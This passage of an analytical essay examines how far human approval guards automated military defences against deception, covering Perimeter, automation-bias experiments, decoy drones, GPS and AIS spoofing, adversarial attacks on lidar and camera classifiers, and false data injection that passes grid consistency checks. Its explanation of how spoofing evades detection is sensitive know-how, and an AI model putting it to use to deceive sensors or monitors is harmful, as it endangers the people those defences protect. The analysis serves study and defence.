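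A more basic problem with deciding in advance is that a commander who decides early is calmer but knows less. The crew of the Gettysburg did not know that their friend-or-foe equipment had failed. A commander who had set limits a week earlier, assuming the equipment worked, would have been better rested but would have made the same mistake. Even well-chosen limits also give an adversary time to study them while they remain fixed. Anyone who relies on early judgement has to reconsider it often and know when its assumptions no longer hold.

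### Who answers for a response nobody foresaw

Heller accepts that no one may be criminally responsible if a commander sets sensible limits and switches a battery to automatic, and the battery then destroys something that nobody had thought of. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough, and a commander who could not have imagined the result had none of these. The commander's superiors are not responsible either, because they answer only for crimes their subordinates commit, and there was no crime.

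He replies that the same gap already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for an enemy tank and fires on it has committed no war crime, however careless the mistake. The objection therefore succeeds only if automatic weapons make more of these blameless errors than people do. Often somebody will be to blame. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, the programmer who tested it may have known of the flaw even if the officer who activated it did not.

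This reply works only for the first surprise. Heller himself says that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after continuing to use a weapon they knew had behaved unpredictably. Once a spoofed signal has triggered a shot, anyone who leaves the limits unchanged knows that another could do the same. On the ICRC's view, that possibility was foreseeable even before the first shot.

Heller's comparison also leaves out scale. The soldier's mistake affects one ambulance, but a flaw shared by many launchers can cause a series of wrong shots that all fall into the same legal gap. It helps to define accountability more broadly than criminal guilt. CNAS says that people who use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot fully predict must take responsibility for that uncertainty, and that commanders must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants and consider spoofing as a possible cause. The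 Cipher Brief adds that accountability cannot rest on an operator's last click under fire, and that armed forces should assign it while they design the system. In practice, somebody would have to sign for the limits and for what happens when an adversary exploits them. Even then, nobody would have decided on an unforeseen death, and those who think that a person must decide on every killing will not accept a signature as a substitute.

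### Automatic response as a commitment

Automation can commit a defender to retaliating, as well as help it cope with haste, jamming or human error. An attacker who believes that retaliation will come even after the other side's leaders are dead has little to gain by killing them first.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, for this purpose, and it entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described how it worked:

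1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions.
3. If such signs appear, the system checks its communication links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack follow for some period, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

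The duty officers could then fire small command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles as they flew across the country.

Accounts disagree about that last human step. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that the system would launch all missiles automatically once light, radioactivity and pressure sensors triggered it. Vitaly Katayev, a former Central Committee adviser, called it operational but not completely automatic. Two other officials said the leadership had considered and rejected an automatic version, and one of them said Korobushin had advised against it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described an automated system in 1993 and a "semi-automatic" one by 2007. Later research mostly supports the version with people in the bunker, but nobody outside Russia can inspect the system.

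Perimeter's defenders argue that it makes a launch on a false warning less likely. A leader who sees missiles on a radar screen has minutes to choose between launching on evidence that may be wrong and perhaps never launching at all. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. The automatic part responds to explosions on the ground, which are much harder to fake than a radar track. This is probably the strongest argument for an automatic nuclear response. One flaw is that the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy that had not heard of it.

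An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after it has detected an attack, so automation would support a promise never to strike first. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1987, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it as a way for the United States to reassure rivals who feared that powerful AI would give it overwhelming military superiority. Rivals would need to verify that the constraint was real and that nobody was building unconstrained replacements. Such weapons would also have to make up a large enough part of the arsenal, because otherwise the country could attack with the rest. The trigger would have to be proof against deception by either side. Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative and far outside current policy.

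The last condition is unusually demanding because both sides have a reason to cheat. The owner of a shield could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons for a first strike, and a rival could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Perimeter is vulnerable in the same two ways. An attacker who could suppress the sensor readings, or make the links to Moscow appear to work, might escape retaliation. Someone inside the Soviet system who could fake the readings and cut the links might bypass the normal chain of command and transfer launch authority to a bunker crew.

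Whether it is easier to hide a real signal or forge a false one depends on the sensor. Patell and Guest note that hiding a signal often requires only jamming, while forging an authenticated message is harder. For physical sensors such as radar or seismometers, producing a false sign of attack may be easier than suppressing every true one. Requiring several kinds of evidence at once makes the trigger harder to set off by mistake, but it also gives an attacker more places to block it.

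Leaving the final decision to a person, as most accounts say the Soviets did, guards against a false trigger but weakens the promise of retaliation, because the person may refuse. The officers in the bunker would also have had little to go on beyond the same sensors and a silent telephone. Patell and Guest suggest a more modest constraint, a weapon that disables itself on entering forbidden territory. Detecting the weapon's location is simpler than determining whether someone has attacked, although an adversary may be able to fake the location too.

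## The case that a person's approval protects little by itself

People who hold the third view think many approvers are in much the same position as the officers in Perimeter's bunker. They can refuse to fire, but may have no reason to refuse if they see only a sensor's false reading.

Versions of this argument became common in 2026, as American forces used AI to speed up targeting in the war with Iran. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) notes that nearly everyone wants a human to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but argues that people take too much comfort from this.

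### Same display, same deception

Suppose an adversary fakes 100 threats well enough to fool the software, which recommends a response to each. An approver who sees only the software's display rejects 10 of the responses, perhaps on a hunch, and approves the other 90. An approver with a separate source of information that the adversary has not deceived rejects 90. These numbers are invented for illustration.

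| Who checks the recommendation | Evidence | Fakes rejected | False responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0 | 100 |
| One person | The same display | 10 | 90 |
| Two people who notice the same oddities | The same display | 10 | 90 |
| One person | A separate source | 90 | 10 |
| Software | A separate source | 90 | 10 |

The last row assumes that software can compare the two sources as well as a person can. If so, the whole gain comes from the independent evidence, whether a person or software checks it. A second approver adds nothing here because both people look at the same picture and doubt the same things. Even if their doubts were unrelated, they would still let through 81 of the 100 fakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 100).

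In general, for any one fake,

P(false response) = P(the fake fools the software) × P(the person approves, given that it fooled the software)

The second factor is easy to get wrong, because an approver who rejects most accidental false alarms may reject far fewer of the fakes that fool the software. Accidental alarms often look odd, as the 1980 one did, whereas those fakes look right. Suppose that 5% of fakes fool the software, and that the approver rejects 90% of accidental false alarms in exercises but only 10% of those fakes. Then 4.5% of all fakes lead to a response, nine times the 0.5% that the exercise results would suggest.

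One objection is that two people with the same display may still know different things. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how two American warships had the same radar data on an Iranian airliner in July 1988. The USS Vincennes shot it down, killing 290 people, while the captain of the USS Sides held fire because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft. His knowledge of how combat aircraft fly served as a kind of separate evidence. However, nobody was trying to deceive him. An adversary who wanted him to shoot would have made the track behave like an attack, so such knowledge protects better against accidents and clumsy fakes than against careful fakes.

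A trick that fools one sensor is less likely to fool a second sensor of a different type. Bode and Watts quote the manufacturer Thales on an infrared camera for its Crotale air defence system. Thales says that a radar operator sees something on a screen without knowing what it is, but the camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales is advertising its product, but the principle is sound, because a false radar echo doesn't come with a matching heat image.

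The approver also has to know that the sources are separate. Two reports derived from one spoofed radar look like corroboration to anyone who cannot trace them to it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where its data came from. She was commenting on the news that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI.

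Even independent evidence doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots in a simulator, fed them false navigation data and observed where they looked. In one scenario, the main display led them towards the wrong airport while a map on the next screen still showed their true position. In another, they approached Tampa in weather that blocked their view outside. The display exaggerated their speed and led them to the wrong one of two parallel runways, but another instrument showed a lower speed.

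Before the flights, the most qualified students expressed the most confidence in GPS, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Confidence in GPS makes a pilot less likely to suspect it when something seems wrong, though that is not the same as being easy to deceive.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on whether people accept bad advice from software in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had to decide from the features of an aircraft in a picture whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

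In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated probability of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

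That conclusion needs some caution, because changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake when about half of the advice is right. The participants were also barely better than guessing at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing would be sensible to listen to a well-tested program.

Kahn's later work suggests that military personnel do this task differently from the general public, although Horowitz and Kahn had defended using the public because they saw no reason to expect a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original sample. They concentrated on the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice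 against the picture. The cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

Even the civilians usually resisted bad advice, but all the participants could see the aircraft. In the terms of the table above, they had a separate source, which the AI's mistake did not alter. A spoofed radar gives the approver a false picture and a false classification that agree with each other. The 8% and 18% error rates come from people who had good evidence, so we can infer little from them about people who have none.

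The experiment also has two other features that probably make people look better than they would at a radar console:

- Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's classification first. The Patriot experiments that Heller cites suggest that misleading early cues stick.
- The error rates count only people who switched to a wrong answer. Somebody who had already misidentified the aircraft, and whom the bad advice then reassured, does not count as biased.

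It's less clear whether surveys in general overstate or understate the problem. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on theirs, and no lives depended on their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by hurrying and had no stake in the answers. Studies in which experts did a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. This suggests an officer who takes the job seriously would do better than a survey respondent.

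People have little reason to rely on an adviser that is wrong half the time, but a military system in service may be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be more likely to accept a false reading from a reliable system if someone spoofs it.

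The aircraft experiments could not test whether people overlook a threat when the software gives no warning, because participants always had a picture to judge and could change their answer only after receiving advice.

### When adding a person makes decisions worse

Approval can do harm if the approver overrules the software more often when it is right than when it is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human in the loop does.

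Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For decisions between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a response, the shortfall was 0.27.

These averages combine two opposite results: adding a person made the AI worse by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better than people, but where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one research group that used the same set-up for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the software.

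Their recent update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, points the same way. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone, but across 171 comparisons they did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That figure deserves some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Generative AI is also less similar to radar classification than most of the systems in the 2024 analysis are.

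In the update, combinations of a person and an AI tended to do better when the two did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the independence argument well, since we would expect it if people contribute most by doing something the software doesn't do.

Neither analysis deals specifically with an adversary who adapts to the software, which limits how far they count against human approval. An AI that beats people on ordinary traffic may still be wrong about almost every fake, because the adversary chooses fakes that fool it. A person has an advantage over the AI on those fakes if they have a separate source, as the people classifying birds did, but not if they see only the same display.

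The approver doesn't know which alarms are fake, so they have to judge all of them. They may overrule the software on many genuine threats for every fake they catch.

### Long watches and false alarms

Approvers at a radar console also have to pay attention for hours while almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reporting its occasional double steps. After about half an hour they were already missing noticeably more of the double steps.

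Software can take over the watching, but the approver then has to deal with its alarms. In an invented example, a system observes 10,000 objects in a month, 10 of which are real threats. It detects nine of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects, producing about 100 false alarms. Although the detector is good by most standards, only 9 of its 109 alarms, or 8%, are real. Someone who rejected every alarm without looking would be right 92% of the time.

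People adapt to odds like these. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms had proved true. An operator who did this without examining each alarm would approve a response to roughly 8% of them and, on average, to fewer than one of the nine real threats.

An adversary could reduce the share of real alarms from 8% to about 4% by adding 100 fake ones in the same month, which would give the crew even more reason to dismiss alarms.

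The opposite habit is just as useful to an adversary. A crew whose alarms have always been right may learn to approve them automatically, and then one convincing fake is enough to win approval. In both cases the crew relies more on the record of past alarms than on the evidence for the present one.

### The operator's role in air defence

Bode and Watts compiled information on 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have used, and argue that operators have gone from active control to passive supervision. This happened through successive software updates that automated one task after another, rather than through a single decision. It left people with a role that Bode and Watts call minimal but "impossibly complex". An operator has little to do most of the time, but then has to work out within seconds whether a complicated system has made a mistake.

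In automatic mode, several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper naval gun and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes 9 or 10 seconds and can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing India's missile shield have said it is so automated that a human may be needed only to abort an interception.

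These figures come from open sources, including publicity from manufacturers, who have a reason to advertise a fast response, and Bode and Watts call their catalogue indicative. Rules of engagement are often secret, so the existence of an automatic mode doesn't show how often crews use it. Six seconds is how quickly the machine can act, which may be much less than the time the crew could safely take. In the earlier example, a single fast missile left a person 16 seconds.

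Still, when crews do use such a mode, nobody could realistically question a classification, consult another sensor and abort within six seconds. Bode and Watts call this kind of control meaningless and say designers have unintentionally set operators up to fail.

Bode and Watts also argue that long use of these weapons has created an unspoken norm. They say armed forces are getting used to much weaker human control than the "meaningful human control" their governments discuss at the UN. This is plausible but harder to establish than the change in the operator's role, because they infer the norm mainly from equipment and a handful of accidents.

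### Can training, time and better displays help?

Supporters of human approval can reply that much of this evidence concerns badly prepared people with poor tools. Their best evidence is the West Point results, in which cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The cadets, unlike the civilians, all came from one American institution. They were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice.

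The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the only danger is ordinary error, but an adversary who deceives its sensors benefits from that trust. Training officers to trust tested equipment could make this worse. Practice with deception may be more useful. Durieux and colleagues cite earlier work in which pilots trusted their avionics less after a simulated attack, though a pilot who has lost trust in an instrument may also ignore it when it is right.

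More time helps a little. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less time or could see less. But extra time is useful only to an approver who has something to check.

The evidence on displays is mixed. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis displays. A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's explanation or confidence level made no significant difference. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. But an explanation based on a spoofed signal may make the false classification more convincing.

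Some apparent automation bias may also be obedience to a rule. Keating summarises a report in *+972 Magazine* that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that identified suspected Hamas members as targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think early claims that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the way the Israeli military used Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, training the operators would have changed little, because commanders had decided to tolerate errors.

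### Three different conclusions

People who agree that approval by itself protects little draw opposite conclusions. Bode and Watts want stricter law, and support a treaty that makes meaningful human control an obligation. They set three conditions for such control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's decisions. Taken literally, the last condition would probably rule out a six-second automatic mode, even on a ship with no other defence against an incoming missile. The conditions also do not explicitly require an independent source of evidence. An operator could understand the radar and its weaknesses well and still have no way to tell a good fake from a real missile.

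Others would improve the evidence. In the Iran war, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children, probably because of outdated data. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven, its targeting system, to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This could catch a record that conflicts with newer information, but it won't help if every record comes from the same false source. Of the three approaches, improving the evidence responds most directly to deception, but it works only if the new evidence comes from a source the adversary hasn't influenced.

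The remaining option is to remove the approver. The machine might do better without a person who sees only the same display, stops 10 fakes in 100 and sometimes blocks a response to a real threat. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support removal where the AI is the better judge, and Heller's argument for deciding before the fight also favours it. But removing the approver in the opening example would raise the number of false responses from 90 to 100. Ten more wrongly blocked network connections might be acceptable in exchange for speed, but ten more missiles fired at airliners would not be.

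## How sensors are deceived and how far deception can be detected

If software could reliably tell a fake threat from a real one, a person's approval would add little protection against deception, even if the person had a separate source of information. How well software can do this therefore matters to all three views, and it depends on what the sensor measures and how much the adversary knows about the checks.

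### Decoys on the radar screen

The best-documented false radar targets of recent years are physical objects, such as the cheap decoys that Russia has mixed with its Shahed attack drones against Ukraine since 2024. DroneXL (2024), relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, described a small drone that Ukrainian forces call Parody, designed to look like a Shahed on radar. A more common type is the foam-bodied Gerbera. It costs $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, which also reports that decoys make up 35 to 40% of the drones in large attacks. The German foundation KAS gives a similar share for February 2026, when about 63% of 5,059 long-range drones were of the Shahed type and most of the others were decoys.

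Ukraine's radar crews apparently cannot tell armed drones from decoys. Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys* quotes an air force spokesman, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, as saying that each drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. Ukrainian forces therefore try to jam or shoot down all of them. For that radar, the decoys are close to the perfect fakes in the earlier threshold example.

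A closer look does not always help either. In late 2025 Ukrainians first saw a Shahed carrying a real R-60 air-to-air missile, and Russia has since begun fitting mock-ups of the missile to other Shaheds. The mock-ups work better because some of the missiles are real. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, quoted in Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, thinks they are meant to intimidate pilots and draw interceptors.

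Even if a new classifier could recognise every Gerbera, ignoring them would be dangerous, because drones of the same type can pose different threats. Russia has also used the Gerbera for reconnaissance and as an attack drone. UNITED24 Media reported that in February 2026 Ukrainians found a mount for carrying smaller attack drones on a Gerbera they had brought down.

It is hard to tell from interception figures how much the decoys achieve. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, Ukraine claimed to have stopped about 83% of more than 1,900 drones, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The rate was 77% for jet-powered Shaheds and 91% for a group that combined conventional Shaheds with decoys. Destroyed decoys count as successes in the 91%, even though their purpose may have been to waste the defender's effort.

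Electronic equipment can also send false echoes to a radar, making it show objects that aren't there. Most of what armed forces know about this technique is secret, so outsiders can't say how well modern radars handle it.

### False positions at sea and in the air

There is far more public evidence about satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position and the time from weak satellite signals, and a stronger transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. Civilian GPS signals are typically neither encrypted nor authenticated, so most receivers cannot check who sent them.

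Within a day of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, the displays of ships in the Gulf showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian soil. The shipping intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships on 28 February, according to *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that the total passed 1,650 on 7 March. These counts are rough. Lloyd's List Intelligence found only 655 affected vessels over the first few days of the war, so the two firms must be counting differently. Most of this interference was probably aimed at drones and missiles and affected merchant ships incidentally.

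Aircraft have the same problem. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, and that a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. Two large waves of jamming hit northern Europe in November 2026. In one incident, interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland, and the crew climbed away and landed on time from another direction. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, quotes a Danish naval officer who mostly blames Russia for the interference over Stockholm, and an analyst who suspects a ship that had switched off its tracker. Aircraft data revealed the interference but not who caused it.

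Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes the position from GPS. The data analyst Bjorn Bergman described to Euronews (2021) several ways a false AIS track can arise. A faulty unit may report that a ship is in the Himalayas, a ship whose GPS has been deceived may unintentionally broadcast the wrong position, or somebody may invent a whole voyage and feed it into the data stream.

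Starting from false tracks of Swedish navy ships, Bergman searched a global database for the same technical pattern and found it in tracks of nearly 100 American and European naval vessels. SkyTruth (2021) reports that after months of work he could confirm false positions for 15 of them, from seven countries. In June 2021 a false track put the British destroyer HMS Defender within a few kilometres of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed the ship in dock at Odesa. Todd Humphreys, in comments on the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's website, says such a fake is easy to produce.

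A navy is unlikely to open fire because of an AIS track alone. But crews use AIS, along with other evidence, to decide which contacts are harmless, so a false track can make another sensor's error more believable.

### Cameras, lidar and the classifiers behind them

A lidar measures distances by bouncing laser pulses off its surroundings. Like a camera, it usually passes its data to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples which patterns belong to which objects. In effect, the classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and an attacker looks for a change that moves an input into the wrong region. The change may look trivial to a person, like the tape that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

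*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers demonstrated both camera patches and false lidar returns in the laboratory and in the field. There is much less public evidence of enemies using such attacks than of enemies attacking GPS. Russia's mock-up missiles are a documented wartime case of visual deception, but they are reportedly meant to deceive Ukrainian pilots.

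Wasif and colleagues tested a defence in a driving simulator by making a phantom obstacle appear in a car's lidar data. Their software combines three warning signs:

- the car is not following its planned path;
- a collision is close;
- the lidar pattern differs from patterns in clean data.

Each sign gets a value *r* between 0 and 1 and a learned weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1. The overall risk score is

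risk = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃)

When the score passes a threshold, the software mixes a safer action, such as braking, into the car's own plan. A person can still override it. With this defence, 11% of the lidar attacks succeeded, as did 34% of the attacks that tampered with the steering and acceleration commands.

The 11% is less encouraging than it looks because an attack counted as successful only if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of it. If a phantom obstacle only made the car brake unnecessarily, the attack counted as a failure, yet someone who wants to trigger a defensive response is trying to make the system act for no reason. The simulated attacker also repeated much the same trick and did not adapt to the defence.

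The formula is also less sensitive than Wasif and colleagues suggest when they write that one strong warning sign is enough to raise the score. If the three weights are equal, one sign at its maximum gives a score of only 0.33, and all three together give 0.70. Whether a single sign triggers the defence therefore depends on the learned weights and the threshold.

This test used a whole simulated car, so its result can't be applied to the classifier in a missile battery, and armed forces seldom publish comparable figures. Research on image classifiers gives some reason for pessimism. Published defences have often worked against known attacks but failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them, so it would be unwise to assume that any current classifier can withstand a determined attacker who has had time to study it.

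### What the main defences can establish

**Authentication** checks who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and attaches it. The receiver then checks the code against the message. If someone without the key wrote or altered the message, the code won't match.

Authenticated AIS would stop an outsider from faking a voyage for HMS Defender. It would not help with a real ship whose GPS had been deceived, because the ship would attach a valid code to a false position. Authentication also cannot protect radar or lidar from false echoes, because a target such as an enemy missile adds no code to the signal it reflects. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes existing defences for GPS, including authentication and special antennas, as often too expensive for small private aircraft.

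**Plausibility checks** ask whether the readings describe something physically possible. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, applied such checks to AIS reports from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their method has four steps:

1. From a ship's recent reports, predict where it should be next if it keeps its speed and heading.
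2. Flag a report if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land.
3. Confirm an anomaly only if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window have flags.
4. Look for other ships that jumped in the same area at the same time. If there are none, assume that the ship has a faulty transmitter or is falsifying its own position.

The method found 17,936 anomalies on 2,663 ships, concentrated in 31 zones, at least 22 of which had strong evidence of spoofing. Nobody has an independent record of where all these ships were, so Raymaker and colleagues looked for false alarms in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The method flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships in the typical port and never more than 1%. Thirteen of the 31 zones also matched spoofing that others had documented.

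*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) found recurring patterns in the Baltic that look like large-scale spoofing, but its rules also flag events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data errors.

The 2026 ship study is good evidence that software can detect crude, widespread spoofing, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a fake made for one defender. By design, the method misses displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and deception that affects only one ship. An adversary who wanted to provoke a particular warship would probably prefer all three. Loosening the rules would catch more deception but also raise more false alarms. In the peak month in the Gulf of Mexico, the strict rules flagged 13 ships, while counting every ship with even one implausible report flagged 1,196.

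The method is also slow. The median anomaly lasted 40 minutes, so a system that waited for 30 minutes of evidence would confirm it only when it was mostly over. That is too late to help decide whether to fire at a missile, but the method can show in advance where GPS is less reliable. For example, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after a spoofing incident in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions at the same place in data from the previous January.

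**Comparison across sensor types** checks a reading against a source that works in a different way, such as the webcam at Odesa in the case of HMS Defender. It can show that a reading is wrong without showing why. On the night of 29 January 2026, ships approaching Long Beach, California, had trouble with GPS, and data from ships, aircraft and shore stations all contained anomalies, including reported speeds above 100 knots. The likely cause was a GPS test, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026). An automated system that treated confirmed interference as a sign of attack would probably have been wrong that night.

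**Active probing** means changing something and checking whether the signal reacts as a real one would. For example, a radar can vary its pulses unpredictably, so that a device producing false echoes has to react to each new pulse. The 2025 antenna study applies a similar idea to GPS. When the antenna's orientation changes, signals from real satellites should strengthen or weaken by different amounts, because the satellites are in different parts of the sky. Signals from a single spoofing transmitter all arrive from one direction, so they tend to change together. The method needs only measurements that ordinary receivers already make.

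Probing is attractive because the adversary has to respond correctly to something they could not prepare for. But it takes time, and a radar that probes reveals itself. An adversary who learns how the defender probes can also prepare for it.

### False readings that agree with one another

Power-grid monitoring provides an exact account of what consistency checks cannot detect. A control centre collects *m* meter readings, *z*, and uses them to estimate *n* quantities, *x*, that describe the state of the grid. There are usually more readings than unknowns, so the readings can be checked against one another. In a simplified linear model,

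*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state of the grid, and *e* is ordinary measurement error. The software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, with more weight on the more accurate meters. It then measures how far the readings are from what the estimate implies, and raises an alarm if

‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ > τ

where τ is a threshold. One badly wrong meter usually makes this mismatch large. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can add errors of the form *Hc*, for any *c*, without changing the mismatch at all. The estimate moves by exactly *c*, so

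(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

For example, suppose a quantity has a true value of 10. Two meters measure it directly, and a third measures twice its value. All three are equally accurate.

| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
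| One meter altered | 15.1 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 10.8 | 4.7 |
| All three altered by *Hc*, with *c* = 5 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 0.14 |

The meters could have shown the readings in the last row if the true value had been 15. A consistency check can reject only impossible combinations of readings, so it would not detect that these are false. For the same reason, it would not detect a false ship track that stays at sea and keeps to a sensible speed.

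Such an attack is hard to carry out on a real grid. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which normally only the control centre knows. They also have to control the right meters, many of which are in protected places, though they may need only a few. In simulations on a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. The linear model is less accurate for large grids, which may limit the damage.

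Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may notice something odd. This supports keeping people involved, but Liu and colleagues did not test how often operators would notice, and an operator who sees only the estimated state may see nothing unusual.

The theorem also suggests a defence, which is to protect enough meters to determine the state of the grid by themselves. Every false addition of this kind must then disagree with at least one protected meter. In the example, protecting any one of the three meters would be enough. Adding meters that the attacker can also alter makes the attack more laborious but does not prevent it.

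An attack may succeed even after it triggers an alarm, because software that detects bad data must still identify which sensors to ignore. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015) describes attacks in which the grid's software detects bad data but attributes it to accurate meters. A weapon system with the same weakness could detect that two sensors disagree and discard the accurate one.

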